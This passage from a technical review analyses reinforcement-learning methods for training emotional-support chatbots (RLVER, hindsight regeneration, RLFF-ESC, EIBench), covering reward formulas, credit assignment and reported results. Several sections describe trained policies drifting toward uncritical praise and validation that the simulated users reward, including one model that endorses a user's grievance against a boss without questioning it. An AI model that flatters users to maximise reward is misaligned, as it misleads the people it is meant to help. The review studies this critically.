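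Wang and colleagues do not report $\lambda$, $\gamma$ or the value function's predictions, so it is unclear how unevenly PPO credited the turns in their runs. The value function also has to learn from the same final scores as the policy, so its early predictions are likely to be poor.

### PPO and GRPO results

Wang and colleagues tested each model on 100 new SAGE scenarios. They counted a conversation as a success if the score reached 100 and as a failure if it ended below 10. The "thinking" versions wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

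| Model | Final score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |

The gain from training is far too large to be chance. The best version comes close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, with the same eight intentions, so some of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. RAPO used one simulated user for training and another for testing, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods. RLVER also raised scores in casual conversation, from 37.8 to 62.1 for the best version, but SAGE supplied those users as well.

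The comparison between PPO and GRPO does not settle whether uneven credit helps. PPO scores 7.2 points higher than GRPO with thinking and 6.6 points lower without it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 30, the standard error of such a gap is about 4 points, so either difference could be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, the GRPO thinking model scores 77.7 instead of 72.0, and on a sample of 30 test scenarios it reached 83.8, above PPO's 79.7. GRPO also used four rollouts per scenario, while PPO used one. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with EIBench compare terminal-only training with turn-level credit more directly.

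### What the trained models did differently

A language-model judge rated the models on five abilities from 1 to 5. The PPO thinking model scored highest on empathic depth (3.56) and insight into the user's core problem (3.44), compared with 3.10 and 3.02 for the GRPO thinking model. The PPO model without thinking scored highest on offering solutions (3.77). On the insight scale, a 3 means the model grasps the central conflict and a 4 means it points out a pattern across several events, so even the best model did not consistently offer users a new view of their situation.

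Wang and colleagues credit explicit reasoning with the deeper empathy. They observed that models without it tended to fall back on safe lines such as "I'm here for you". This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the non-thinking models were also instructed to give brief, casual replies with interjections, and short replies leave less room for insight.

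Training shifted the models towards emotional validation. On a scale from −5 (prioritises practical solutions) to +5 (prioritises validation), the untrained model scored well below zero, while the PPO and GRPO thinking models reached 4.08 and 3.92. Praise and what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy became much more common, with deep empathy increasing about eightfold in the PPO thinking model. That category includes restating the user's problem and inferring hidden intentions, but also self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view. Advice stayed rare, though in the PPO thinking model its average effect on the user went from negative to positive.

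Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Some of the change was probably an improvement, since the untrained model's replies made users feel worse on average, whichever strategy it used. But we would also expect more praise and validation from a policy that had learned to soothe users, and the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. The prompt for the judge that labels strategies includes five kinds of question, but the published curves cover only praise, deep empathy, help with venting, advice and problem analysis, so they do not show whether the policy asked more or fewer questions after training.

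In one published conversation, the user's boss has interrupted their presentation and said their idea lacked depth. In four replies, the PPO thinking model never asks what the idea was or considers whether the boss had a point. It says that the user was treated unfairly and that speaking up showed leadership. This user's hidden intention was to receive praise and support, so the model gave what the simulation rewarded. The RLVER policy that endorsed a user's hostile account of a conflict was similarly uncritical, although that user wanted something else.

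### Training with more demanding users

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made the simulated users stricter and more reserved. Standard users often respond well to general encouragement even when it misses their hidden intention. Stricter users reveal less about that intention and want the policy to address it explicitly. Given the same replies, standard users reacted positively to 52.4% and stricter users to 33.1%.

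Training with stricter users lowered scores, even though these users give less credit for stock sympathy. On the standard test, the PPO thinking model scored 66.4 after training with strict users, compared with 79.2 after standard training. Without thinking, the score fell from 61.7 to 19.8, only slightly better than with no training. Models trained with standard users also did better when tested with strict users, scoring 59.6 compared with 44.7 with thinking, and 47.7 compared with 25.9 without.

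Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak policy gets too little positive feedback from strict users to discover what works. The thinking model still gained empathy and insight, but its ability to craft solutions declined. The researchers think this ability declined because most of the model's practice conversations never reached the stage where advice was appropriate.

### Hindsight regeneration

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that also rewarded the final state, but without live practice with a simulated user. The method started from ESConv's human conversations and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate ways they could have gone better. It used finished dialogues to rewrite turns, whereas RAPO later used them only to choose turns for training.

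GPT-3.5 reads a conversation, picks three supporter messages that could have been better, and suggests a replacement for each. The program chooses one replacement at random and discards the original conversation after that point. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 of the human dialogues then writes a new ending for both speakers. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it because ordinary language models made the help-seekers too agreeable. They also trained a "hard" version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards and used it to write some of the endings. GPT-3.5 then predicts the help-seeker's final distress in the new conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, using ten conversations with human ratings as examples. The reward is the initial distress rating minus this prediction.

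The new and original conversations together make a dataset five times the original size. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, learns from this fixed dataset without holding new conversations, which is called offline reinforcement learning. It uses a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the eventual reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V(s')$ is its predicted value. The reward $r$ is zero until the conversation ends, so information about the outcome moves backwards one step at a time, from the last words to the first. The final policy starts from a model that imitates the dataset, written $\pi_\beta$, and favours actions with above-average estimates:

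$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\, e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

This lets the policy combine a good opening from one conversation with a good recovery from another. But Hong and colleagues define an action as a single token and set $\gamma$ to 0.99. If the discount applies at every token, as their equations imply, a final reward 300 supporter tokens away is discounted to about 5% of its value. The outcome would provide little training signal for early replies.

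### Human ratings of the counselling policy

Fifteen people tested each of five chatbots in three conversations of up to 15 turns. They rated comfort and helpfulness from 1 to 5 and reported how far their negative emotion fell.

| Chatbot | Comfort | Helpfulness | Fall in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Imitation of the best ESConv dialogues | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
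| Reinforcement learning on dialogues written from scratch | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best regenerated dialogues | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on regenerated dialogues | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Negative emotion fell most with the full method, but its lead of 0.3 over imitating the regenerated dialogues is only about one standard error if each participant counts once. Participants chose a problem from ESConv's list and discussed it in every conversation, so their ratings may reflect how well a chatbot handled the topic more than relief from real distress.

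Two of the chatbots used the same offline learning algorithm and differed mainly in their training conversations. Both scored 3.5 for comfort, but the one trained on regenerated dialogues scored 4.2 for helpfulness, while the other scored 2.7. Hong and colleagues found that the less helpful chatbot only empathised, while the more helpful one also suggested things to do. Learning from final outcomes therefore did not by itself prevent a policy from relying on sympathy, and the difference came from the training conversations.

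The revisions could also introduce a bias. In the published example, a student complains about pressure from their parents, and the supporter says that the parents probably want what is best. GPT-3.5 flags this as possibly invalidating the student's feelings and replaces it with an acknowledgement and a question about how the pressure feels. Its other two suggestions remove urgency and direct instruction, and both end with a question. All three encourage exploration, but the first also removes the supporter's only alternative reading of the situation. This is a single example, but revisions like these would teach a policy to ask more questions and to challenge the person's view less often.

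### Does a terminal reward leave room for distress to rise?

In principle, a terminal reward allows a supporter to make someone feel worse for a while, since only the final state counts. RLVER's rules leave much less room for this than its formula suggests. If its limit of 10 points per turn applied to the invented dialogues, the exploring dialogue would lose most of its advantage:

| Total fall in distress | Soothing dialogue | Exploring dialogue |
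|---|---|---|
| Three turns, no limit on changes | 16 | 40 |
| Three turns, at most 10 points per turn | 14 | 16 |
| Two turns, at most 10 points per turn | 14 | 6 |

The limit hurts exploration because its benefit arrives in large steps. Ending the conversation one turn early then makes soothing the better choice. (The limit may be loose in practice, since an example in the SAGE paper shows a fall from 50 to 30 after one reply.)

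The turn limit in that example is tight. The user starts at 40, so reaching 100 takes at least six replies with the maximum score. If one reply loses 10 points, it takes seven more perfect replies to reach 100, which uses up all eight turns. A drop below 40 also makes the user's next message more negative, so recovery gets harder.

Stopping at 0 removes any chance to recover. The untrained model failed in 76% of its test conversations, so low scores would rarely have led to good endings early in training. If failures were independent, all four rollouts in a GRPO group would fail about a third of the time, and the algorithm would then be comparing only scores below 10. Stopping at 100 ends the conversation with the full reward once the policy has soothed the user to that score, so the policy gains nothing by saving a difficult question for when the user feels better.

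Even when a conversation lasts long enough, GRPO penalises a good question if the rollout later goes wrong. A value function could prevent this, but only after being trained on enough conversations in which a similar drop led to a recovery.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often a user's score fell and later rose above its starting point, which would directly test whether RLVER learned to tolerate temporary distress. Their strategy data suggest that it did not. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, and their immediate effects also became strongly positive, so a policy rewarded only for immediate reactions might have learned much the same thing.

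Hindsight regeneration has no minimum score that ends a conversation and does not score distress along the way, so the policy has more freedom to take the user through a painful stretch. But almost all the conversations in ESConv worked, so apart from the bad endings GPT-3.5 invented, the policy had few examples to teach it when a painful question won't help.

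## Rewarding simulated futures: RLFF-ESC

A terminal reward records how a conversation ended but not which reply made the difference. A look-ahead reward instead scores each candidate reply by its own simulated ending. *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces RLFF-ESC (Reinforcement Learning from Future-oriented Feedback for Emotional Support Conversations), a system built on this idea. RAPO simulates one reaction to each reply, whereas RLFF-ESC continues the conversation for up to eight more exchanges. A painful question can therefore be rewarded for relief that comes several turns later, although the reward formula also includes a bonus for speed, which counteracts this.

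Two earlier systems described in *EmoTrace* (2026) look ahead only when choosing a reply, not during training. MultiESC chooses a support strategy by estimating how the help-seeker will respond, and ProphetChat simulates the coming conversation before it writes each reply. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used simulated conversations for training in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*. Their planner, a small network called PPDPP, picks one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, and a frozen copy of ChatGPT turns the strategy into a message. RLFF-ESC drops the fixed strategies and trains the language model itself.

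### From four replies to a reward model

Yang and colleagues take conversation histories from ESConv and from ExTES, a collection of 11,177 support dialogues that ChatGPT wrote. They process each history in five steps:

1. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B writes four candidate replies.
2. A simulated user, played by the larger Qwen2.5-72B, answers each one, and the two models carry on the conversation.
3. After each further exchange, a critic (also Qwen2.5-72B) scores how much better the user feels. The simulation stops when the score passes a threshold or after eight further exchanges.
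4. A formula combines the last score and the number of turns into a reward. A second threshold, δ, converts the reward into a label of 1 or 0.
5. A small reward model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, learns to predict the label from the history and the candidate reply.

GRPO starts only after this. The policy writes four replies to a conversation history, and the reward model scores each one without further simulation. The policy also receives a reward of 0.5 for writing its reasoning before the reply in the required format. As in RAPO, GRPO compares only replies to the same history.

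Most of the compute in RLFF-ESC's training goes to the simulations. One history can take 104 model calls: 4 to write the replies, 4 for the first reactions, and 96 for the later replies, reactions and scores. RAPO needs nine. But RLFF-ESC's compute grows in proportion to the length of the simulated future, not exponentially as it would with full branching, and the trained policy runs without simulation. By contrast, ICL-AIF rehearses each new conversation several times and collects feedback from another model, which Deng and colleagues estimate takes about six times as many tokens as answering directly.

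The saving reduces accuracy because each candidate reply gets only one simulated future. A good reply can receive a 0 if that simulation happens to go badly. The reward model can average out some of this noise by learning from many histories, but Yang and colleagues do not report how well it predicts the labels.

### Who continues the conversation

In RLFF-ESC's simulations, the untrained model plays the supporter, so the reward estimates how a conversation will go if that model takes over after the candidate reply. In the invented dialogues, asking what the manager said helps only because the next two replies address the user's real fear. If untrained Qwen followed the question with generic sympathy, the question would probably get a 0. The policy would then learn to avoid a question that it might handle well after training. Running new simulations with the improved policy would reduce this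 problem, but Yang and colleagues describe building the dataset only once.

The simulated user gets even less information, only an emotion, a type of problem and a short description of the situation. It is also told to reply with "only one short and succinct sentence", so it can't reveal much, which limits what exploration can achieve. The instructions don't mention resisting advice or holding back. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for mostly playing overly cooperative help-seekers, and experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) made a similar complaint about a simulated client. If a user improves after almost any friendly reply, simulating further ahead does little to show which reply was better.

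### A score for feeling better

The critic's instructions ask whether the user's issue "has been solved", but the seven permitted answers describe only how the user feels:

| Critic's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Significantly worse | −1 |
| Moderately worse | −0.5 |
| Slightly worse | −0.25 |
| Same | 0 |
| Slightly better | 0.25 |
| Moderately better | 0.5 |
| Significantly better | 1 |

In the tests, the critic gives ten scores, and a conversation succeeds if their average exceeds 0.5. Nine answers of "moderately better" and one of "significantly better" average 0.55, so a single answer can turn a failure into a success. When Yang and colleagues also counted an average of exactly 0.5 as success, success rates rose considerably, but the methods ranked roughly the same.

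### The speed bonus

If $c$ is the critic's last score and $n$ is the number of turns, including the candidate reply's own, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(c + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A conversation with a final score of 1 gets a reward of 0.625 if it takes four turns and 0.5625 if it takes eight. Finishing in four turns instead of eight therefore raises the reward as much as an extra 0.125 on the critic's scale would, which is half the step from "slightly better" to "moderately better".

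The bonus is largest at the very start of a conversation, which is also where exploration usually happens. Finishing in two turns instead of eight raises the reward as much as a 0.375 increase in the critic's score. A reply that leads to a score of 0.6 after two turns therefore ranks above one that leads to 0.8 after eight turns, with a reward of 0.55 compared with 0.4625.

The stopping rule reinforces this preference. The simulation ends as soon as the critic's score passes the threshold, so it cannot show whether the relief would last. Yang and colleagues describe the goal as "enduring" emotional impact, but the reward measures how soon the simulated user first feels clearly better. A policy could earn a high reward by soothing someone whose distress would have returned two turns later.

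The scoring does protect exploration in one way, because the critic gives its first score only after the exchange that follows the candidate reply, and earlier scores do not enter the reward. In the invented exploring dialogue, the rise from 80 to 84 after the first question would therefore not directly reduce the reward. The policy would lose only the bonus for the extra turns it needed.

Deng and colleagues penalized long conversations more heavily. PPDPP loses 0.1 for every turn that does not end the conversation, so finishing in eight turns instead of four lowers its total reward by 0.4 before discounting. PPDPP still did more than offer comfort. Human judges preferred its replies to those of Ask-an-Expert, a prompting method, for suggestions (52% to 12%) and for identifying the problem (31% to 15%), but preferred Ask-an-Expert for comfort (27% to 14%). Deng and colleagues also found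 that Ask-an-Expert, whose advice on emotional support was mostly empathetic, did comparatively well in the first few turns and then fell behind. That finding also covers negotiation and tutoring, so it is only weak evidence that comfort works better early in a conversation than later.

### What the threshold does to the bonus

The reward model learns only from labels that show whether each reward exceeds δ. Depending on δ, these labels can erase the speed bonus or turn it into a strict deadline. Yang and colleagues do not give the value of δ, so the table shows the effect of three possible values, assuming that the simulations stop at a score of 0.5, as the tests do.

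| Simulated result | Reward | Label, δ = 0.315 | Label, δ = 0.5 | Label, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 after 4 turns | 0.625 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 1 after 8 turns | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0.6 after 2 turns | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0.8 after 8 turns | 0.4625 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.315, every conversation that passes the critic's threshold gets a 1 and every other conversation gets a 0, so the labels don't reflect how long success took. At 0.5, a perfect score always gets a 1, but a score of 0.8 gets a 1 only within four turns and a score of 0.6 only within two. At 0.6, even a perfect score gets a 1 only within four turns.

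The effect on the policy also depends on the reward model's output, which Yang and colleagues call simply its prediction. If this is a hard 0 or 1, four replies with the same prediction and the correct format all get an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. If it is a probability, GRPO can still rank the replies by that probability. A reply that usually leads to success would then score higher than one that rarely does, regardless of which succeeds faster.

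### Success rate and average turns

Yang and colleagues test the policy in new simulated conversations of up to eight turns, with GPT-4o as both user and critic. They use two measures from Deng and colleagues. Success rate is the share of conversations that reach the goal before the turn limit, and average turns measures how quickly they reach it.

Success rates are hard to compare between papers. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT succeeded in 76.9% of ESConv cases in Deng and colleagues' tests, where it also played the user and the critic. The newer GPT-4o succeeded in only 30.8% in Yang and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o is unlikely to be that much worse at support. The two sets of tests used different users and critics, and Deng and colleagues' critic used a four-level scale.

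The average number of turns is ambiguous in another way. In Yang and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B with a plain prompt succeeded in 8 of 130 cases (6.15%), with an average of 7.94 turns. Turn counts are whole numbers, and eight of them can't average 7.94, so the figure almost certainly includes failed conversations, which count as eight turns. The average therefore falls when more conversations succeed, even if the successful ones are no shorter than before.

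Neither measure can detect support that takes more than eight turns to work, so a conversation that would have succeeded after twelve counts as a failure. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) extends the limit to ten, but in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), counselling experts played difficult help-seekers in conversations that could last up to 100 turns.

Yang and colleagues checked the critic against three annotators with backgrounds in psychology, who judged whether the user's issue had been resolved in 100 dialogues. The critic agreed with the annotators' majority judgment about as closely as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.786 and 0.798, respectively). This supports using the critic to judge from a transcript whether an issue was resolved, but it does not show that a person in distress would have felt better.

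### Results and ablations

The full system raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ESConv from 26.5% to 41.5%. The untrained model used the same prompt, including the instruction to reason first. With a plainer prompt, it succeeded in only 16.9% of cases.

Three other versions changed how the policy learned. One used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of replies instead of using a reward model. Here, each pair was the best and worst of a group of four simulations. Another version kept GRPO but used a reward model trained to rank replies, and the third used a reward model with no training. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that failures count as eight turns.

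| Qwen2.5-7B on ESConv | Success rate | Average turns | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.5% | 7.58 | 6.4 |
| DPO on the simulations | 31.5% | 7.26 | 5.7 |
| GRPO, ranking reward model | 26.9% | 7.56 | 6.4 |
| GRPO, untrained reward model | 18.5% | 7.66 | 6.2 |
| GRPO, classifier (full system) | 41.5% | 7.18 | 6.0 |

With 130 test cases, the 15-point gain over the untrained model is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The full system's 10-point lead over DPO is less certain. DPO's own 5-point gain could easily be chance, although Yang and colleagues treat it as proof that the simulations are useful.

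Average turns fell from 7.58 to 7.18, and about 60% of that fall comes from the larger number of successes. The successes came only about 0.4 turns sooner. DPO's successes came even sooner, which makes sense because DPO chooses its pairs by the full reward, including the speed bonus. However, the ranking model also learns from an ordering that includes the bonus, and its successes were no faster than the untrained model's. There are too few successes to tell whether the threshold removed a preference for speed.

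With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the policy, RLFF-ESC reached 35.5% on ESConv, compared with 23.4% for ICL-AIF, the best competing method. On ExTES, it led ICL-AIF by about two points with either model.

### The missing test of the horizon

These ablations vary the reward model and the learning algorithm, but not how far into the future conversation the reward extends. DPO, the ranking model and the classifier all use labels from the same simulations. The poor result with an untrained reward model shows that the policy needs a meaningful reward, but such a reward could also come from the user's first reaction.

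A direct test of looking ahead would keep everything else the same but have the critic score each reply right after that reaction. If the policy did just as well, the longer simulations would have used more compute for no benefit. Yang and colleagues' appendices contain training curves, the test of the success threshold, the check of the critic and sample dialogues, but no baseline with an immediate reward. The 15-point gain therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that looking ahead contributed to it.

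*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did vary how many steps ahead its policy predicts. The policy, based on Qwen3-8B, writes a reply and then predicts how the user's needs, view of the situation and emotions will change. It can feed this prediction back into itself to predict further ahead. On short dialogues about everyday emotional situations, success and empathy scores rose as the policy went from predicting one step to three. The gains diminished beyond three steps, which *EmoLLM* attributes to errors accumulating in the predictions.

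This evidence is more direct, but it concerns a different kind of reward. EmoLLM's judge scores whether the predicted change is plausible and fits the chosen strategy, not how much better the user feels afterward. A separate reward covers the user's total improvement over the conversation, regardless of how many steps are predicted. Predicting more steps may have improved the policy's model of the user without making it more likely to choose responses that cause temporary distress.

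A theorem in the EmoLLM paper offers little further support. It states that stopping after $n$ steps changes the estimated return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. At $\gamma = 0.95$, going from one step to three lowers this limit from 19 to about 17.1 times $R_{\max}$. The limit falls, as the theorem promises, but it is so loose that the actual error could be large or small at either depth. It also assumes accurate simulation, which becomes harder to achieve as $n$ grows.

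Zhang and colleagues also retrained RLFF-ESC and RLVER as baselines for EmoLLM, which allows a comparison of look-ahead and terminal rewards. On the same everyday dialogues, RLFF-ESC succeeded in 90.8% of cases and RLVER in 91.1%, compared with 88.7% for the untrained model. RLVER led by 0.6 points on each of three other sets, which covered technical help, medical questions and peer review. With 100 scenarios per set, the two methods are practically tied. Successful conversations with RLFF-ESC took only about 2.5 turns on the emotional set, so there were few later turns over which the two rewards could differ.

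### Human preferences and sample replies

Yang and colleagues had three annotators with backgrounds in psychology compare replies in 100 ESConv dialogues. Overall, the annotators preferred RLFF-ESC to the plain prompt in 92% of comparisons and to ICL-AIF in 74%. RLFF-ESC also beat ICL-AIF by 76% to 24% on exploring the user's situation to identify the problem, which is some evidence against the worry that RLFF-ESC only soothes. But its scores for empathy (78%) and suggestions (76%) were almost the same, so the annotators may have been expressing a general preference rather than judging each criterion separately. They did not compare the trained policy with the untrained one under the same prompt.

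The annotators were also reading replies to other people's problems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not measure changes in users' emotional intensity, so it has nothing comparable to the before-and-after ratings in ESConv.

The sample replies usually soothe the user before exploring the problem. One user has just gone through a sudden breakup. The policy's reply acknowledges that this sounds painful and that being upset is understandable, then asks whether they would like to talk about the date or how they feel now. The reply to a user whose depression gets worse as the days grow shorter is similar. A third user, aged 24, is ashamed of a drinking problem and afraid that counsellors will judge them. The policy's reply praises their courage and self-awareness but contains no questions and does not mention the fear of being judged. ICL-AIF's reply at least mentions that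 many people share that fear.

Two complete conversations show how quickly the policy moves towards a solution. With a user who can't sleep, it asks about stress and coping in its first two replies. When the user admits to a fear of disappointing others, the policy suggests setting aside time each day to reflect instead of asking about the fear. The user likes the idea, two more encouraging replies follow, and the critic gives the conversation 0.8. With a user whose sister is in hospital after an accident, the policy offers practical advice in its first reply. Its only question in four replies is how the user feels about taking the suggested steps. The critic gives this conversation 0.55, just enough to count as a success.

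Yang and colleagues chose these examples and do not include the untrained model's responses, so the examples don't show what training changed. The policy never disagrees with the user or holds a limit in any of them. It comes closest to challenging a user when it tells one that looking after themselves is part of supporting their sister. The simulated users give it little reason to go further, since they go along with nearly everything it suggests in both complete conversations.

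## Redistributing a final score among turns: EIBench

A developer can also divide one final score among the turns afterwards, without simulating how the conversation might continue, but deciding how to divide it is hard. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) trained a reward function to give each utterance a value, so that the values add up to a person's rating of the whole conversation. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) had a frozen language model read the transcript and estimate what each turn had contributed.

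EIBench's simulated user updates its emotional state after every reply, so such estimates aren't needed. Zhu and colleagues built it as both a test and a training environment. Their training method, Centered Turn-Credit GRPO (CTC-GRPO), still scores a conversation by the user's final state, but gives more credit to the turns after which that state improved most. This worked much better than using the final score alone. But it can penalise a painful question that helped the conversation succeed.

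### Four kinds of scene

EIBench has 2,009 scenarios for training and 213 for testing. Only the SUPPORT scenes resemble the conversations in ESConv.

| Scene | Example | The model's task |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | The user has lost their job and hasn't told their family | Comfort and steady the user |
| DEFENSE | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | Keep to the limit while calming the user |
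| REPAIR | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | Admit the mistake and rebuild trust |
| CHARM | The model plays a student meeting a reserved new roommate | Build rapport |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max plays the user and keeps separate scores for negative emotion and relationship, because a user can calm down without trusting the model more. Its instructions normally limit the change after each reply to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases. Conversations last up to eight turns.

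Several instructions make the simulated user harder to soothe with stock sympathy. A generic acknowledgement should move a score by only 1 or 2 points, and a repeated strategy should lose its effect after two or three uses. While negative emotion is above 60, only concrete content about the user's situation can lower it.

### Start, success and failure anchors

The same final level of distress can be a good result in one scenario and a poor one in another, so each scenario has three reference points, called anchors, for each score: where the user starts, a realistic good ending and a clear failure. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro proposed the anchors, and a second language model checked them. In DEFENSE, the success anchor does not require the user to be happy about being refused.

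For a score that starts at $x_0$ and ends at $x$, with success anchor $x_+$ and failure anchor $x_-$, the result is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x - x_0}{x_+ - x_0} & \text{if } x \text{ has moved towards success} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{x - x_0}{x_- - x_0} & \text{if } x \text{ has moved towards failure} \end{cases}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. The final score is the average of the results for emotion and relationship. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 100 in their tables.

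Suppose the user in the invented dialogues has distress anchors of 30 for success and 97 for failure, and that the relationship score never changes. The exploring dialogue lowers distress from 80 to 40, which is 40 of the 50 points needed for full success, or 0.8. Averaging this with 0 for the relationship gives 0.40. The soothing dialogue ends with distress at 64 and gets 0.16 by the same calculation.

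The scale weights drops more heavily than gains when the user starts out very upset. In this example, the user starts 50 points from success but only 17 from failure, so ending one point below the starting score counts about three times as much as ending one point above it. DEFENSE scenes begin with an angry user whose relationship score averages 16, and failure is near 0. If scores in such a scene were equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, the average result would be negative.

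### How CTC-GRPO divides the credit

CTC-GRPO first compares the final scores of the eight rollouts from one scenario, as GRPO does. The only change at this stage is a floor of 0.1 under the standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\max(\text{std}(r),\ 0.1)}$$

The floor keeps GRPO from turning tiny differences in final scores into large advantages. For example, total falls of 40 and 39 points would give final scores of 0.40 and 0.39, with advantages of ±0.05 instead of ±1.

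Next comes the improvement at each turn. With $d_t$ for negative emotion and $q_t$ for the relationship after turn $t$, it is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q_t - q_{t-1}}{100}$$

The obvious way to use $p_t$ would be to multiply it by a weight $\alpha$ and add it to the advantage. But this also changes how whole rollouts compare. If $\bar{p}$ is the average improvement per turn in a rollout, then

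$$\hat{A} + \alpha\, p_t = \big(\hat{A} + \alpha\, \bar{p}\big) + \alpha\,(p_t - \bar{p})$$

The term $\alpha\,\bar{p}$ is the same for every turn, so it acts as a second reward for the whole rollout. Once most conversations improve the user's state, it gives a bonus to every reply in them, including those in the worst rollout of the group. CTC-GRPO removes this term and keeps only the last one:

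$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A} + \alpha\,(p_t - \bar{p})$$

The additions are deviations from an average, so they sum to zero over a rollout. A turn can gain credit only if other turns in the same conversation lose credit.

### The invented dialogues under centred credit

Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 15. The final scores of 0.40 and 0.16 have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the floor has no effect and the final-score advantages are +1 and −1.

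| | Soothing dialogue | Exploring dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement $p_t$ at turns 1, 2, 3 | 0.06, 0.02, 0 | −0.02, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Average improvement | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| 15 × difference from the average | 0.50, −0.10, −0.40 | −1.30, 0.80, 0.50 |
| Final-score advantage | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage used in training | −0.50, −1.10, −1.40 | −0.30, 1.80, 1.50 |

The question about the manager gets −0.30, even though it led to the better ending. Training therefore lowers its probability, though less strongly than that of the reassuring first reply, which gets −0.50. Centred credit reduces the gap between the two replies from 2 points, with the final score alone, to 0.2. In this example, the question's advantage turns negative once the weight $\alpha$ exceeds about 11.5, and the reassurance gets the higher advantage above about 16.7.

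Later relief lowers the question's share of the credit. If the next two replies had each reduced distress by only 4 points, the average improvement would have been lower and the addition for the question would have been −0.40 instead of −1.30. A return would credit the question for the later relief, but in CTC-GRPO only the final-score advantage does so.

The invented dialogues contain larger jumps than EIBench allows, which is 10 points per turn. Under that limit, their final scores would be 0.16 and 0.14, close enough for the floor to shrink the final-score advantages to ±0.1. The question would then get −0.60 and the reassurance +0.30. But if both conversations continued for two more turns, with distress falling by 10 points each turn in one and staying level in the other, the final-score advantages would return to ±1. The question would then get +0.16 and the reassurance −0.46, so training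 would favor the question instead of the reassurance.

### Keeping the total without favouring quick relief

Two methods can leave the total reward of every conversation unchanged and still teach different things. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with EIBench, redistributes a final reward by potential-based shaping. Its agents coordinate everyday matters, such as who will present to a client, and a program checks whether the final plan meets conditions that each side knew privately.

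After each turn, the training program prompts the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The state's potential is higher if that plan would work, and highest if the plan also reflects a private fact that changes which plan is right. Each turn's credit is the change in potential, so the agent can get credit for learning a missing fact before the conversation has succeeded.

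The potential is zero at the start and the end, which satisfies Grześ's condition for tasks that end. If each reply is credited with all the rewards that follow it, the extra rewards from turn $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi_{t-1}$, where $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the potential before the reply. The reply cannot affect this potential, so the extra rewards do not change which reply is better. In CTC-GRPO, the added term $\alpha(p_t - \bar{p})$ depends directly on how the user reacted to the reply, so it can change which reply is better.

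So far, the theoretical advantage has brought little measurable benefit. Kang and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PPO and 26.3% for GRPO. It solved only 8 more of the 240 test tasks than PPO did, a difference that could easily be chance. The method also needs a final result that a program can check, which few supportive conversations have.

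### Training on the final score alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the full method and with one part removed at a time. They used Qwen3-Max as the user when training and testing each version.

| EIBench score, Qwen3-8B | CHARM | DEFENSE | REPAIR | SUPPORT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Final score only | 22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
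| Turn credit without centring | 14.2 | −2.0 | 7.8 | 23.6 | 10.0 |
| Full method without the floor | 37.2 | −11.1 | 10.1 | 30.2 | 14.4 |
| Full method | 37.8 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 43.5 | 22.4 |

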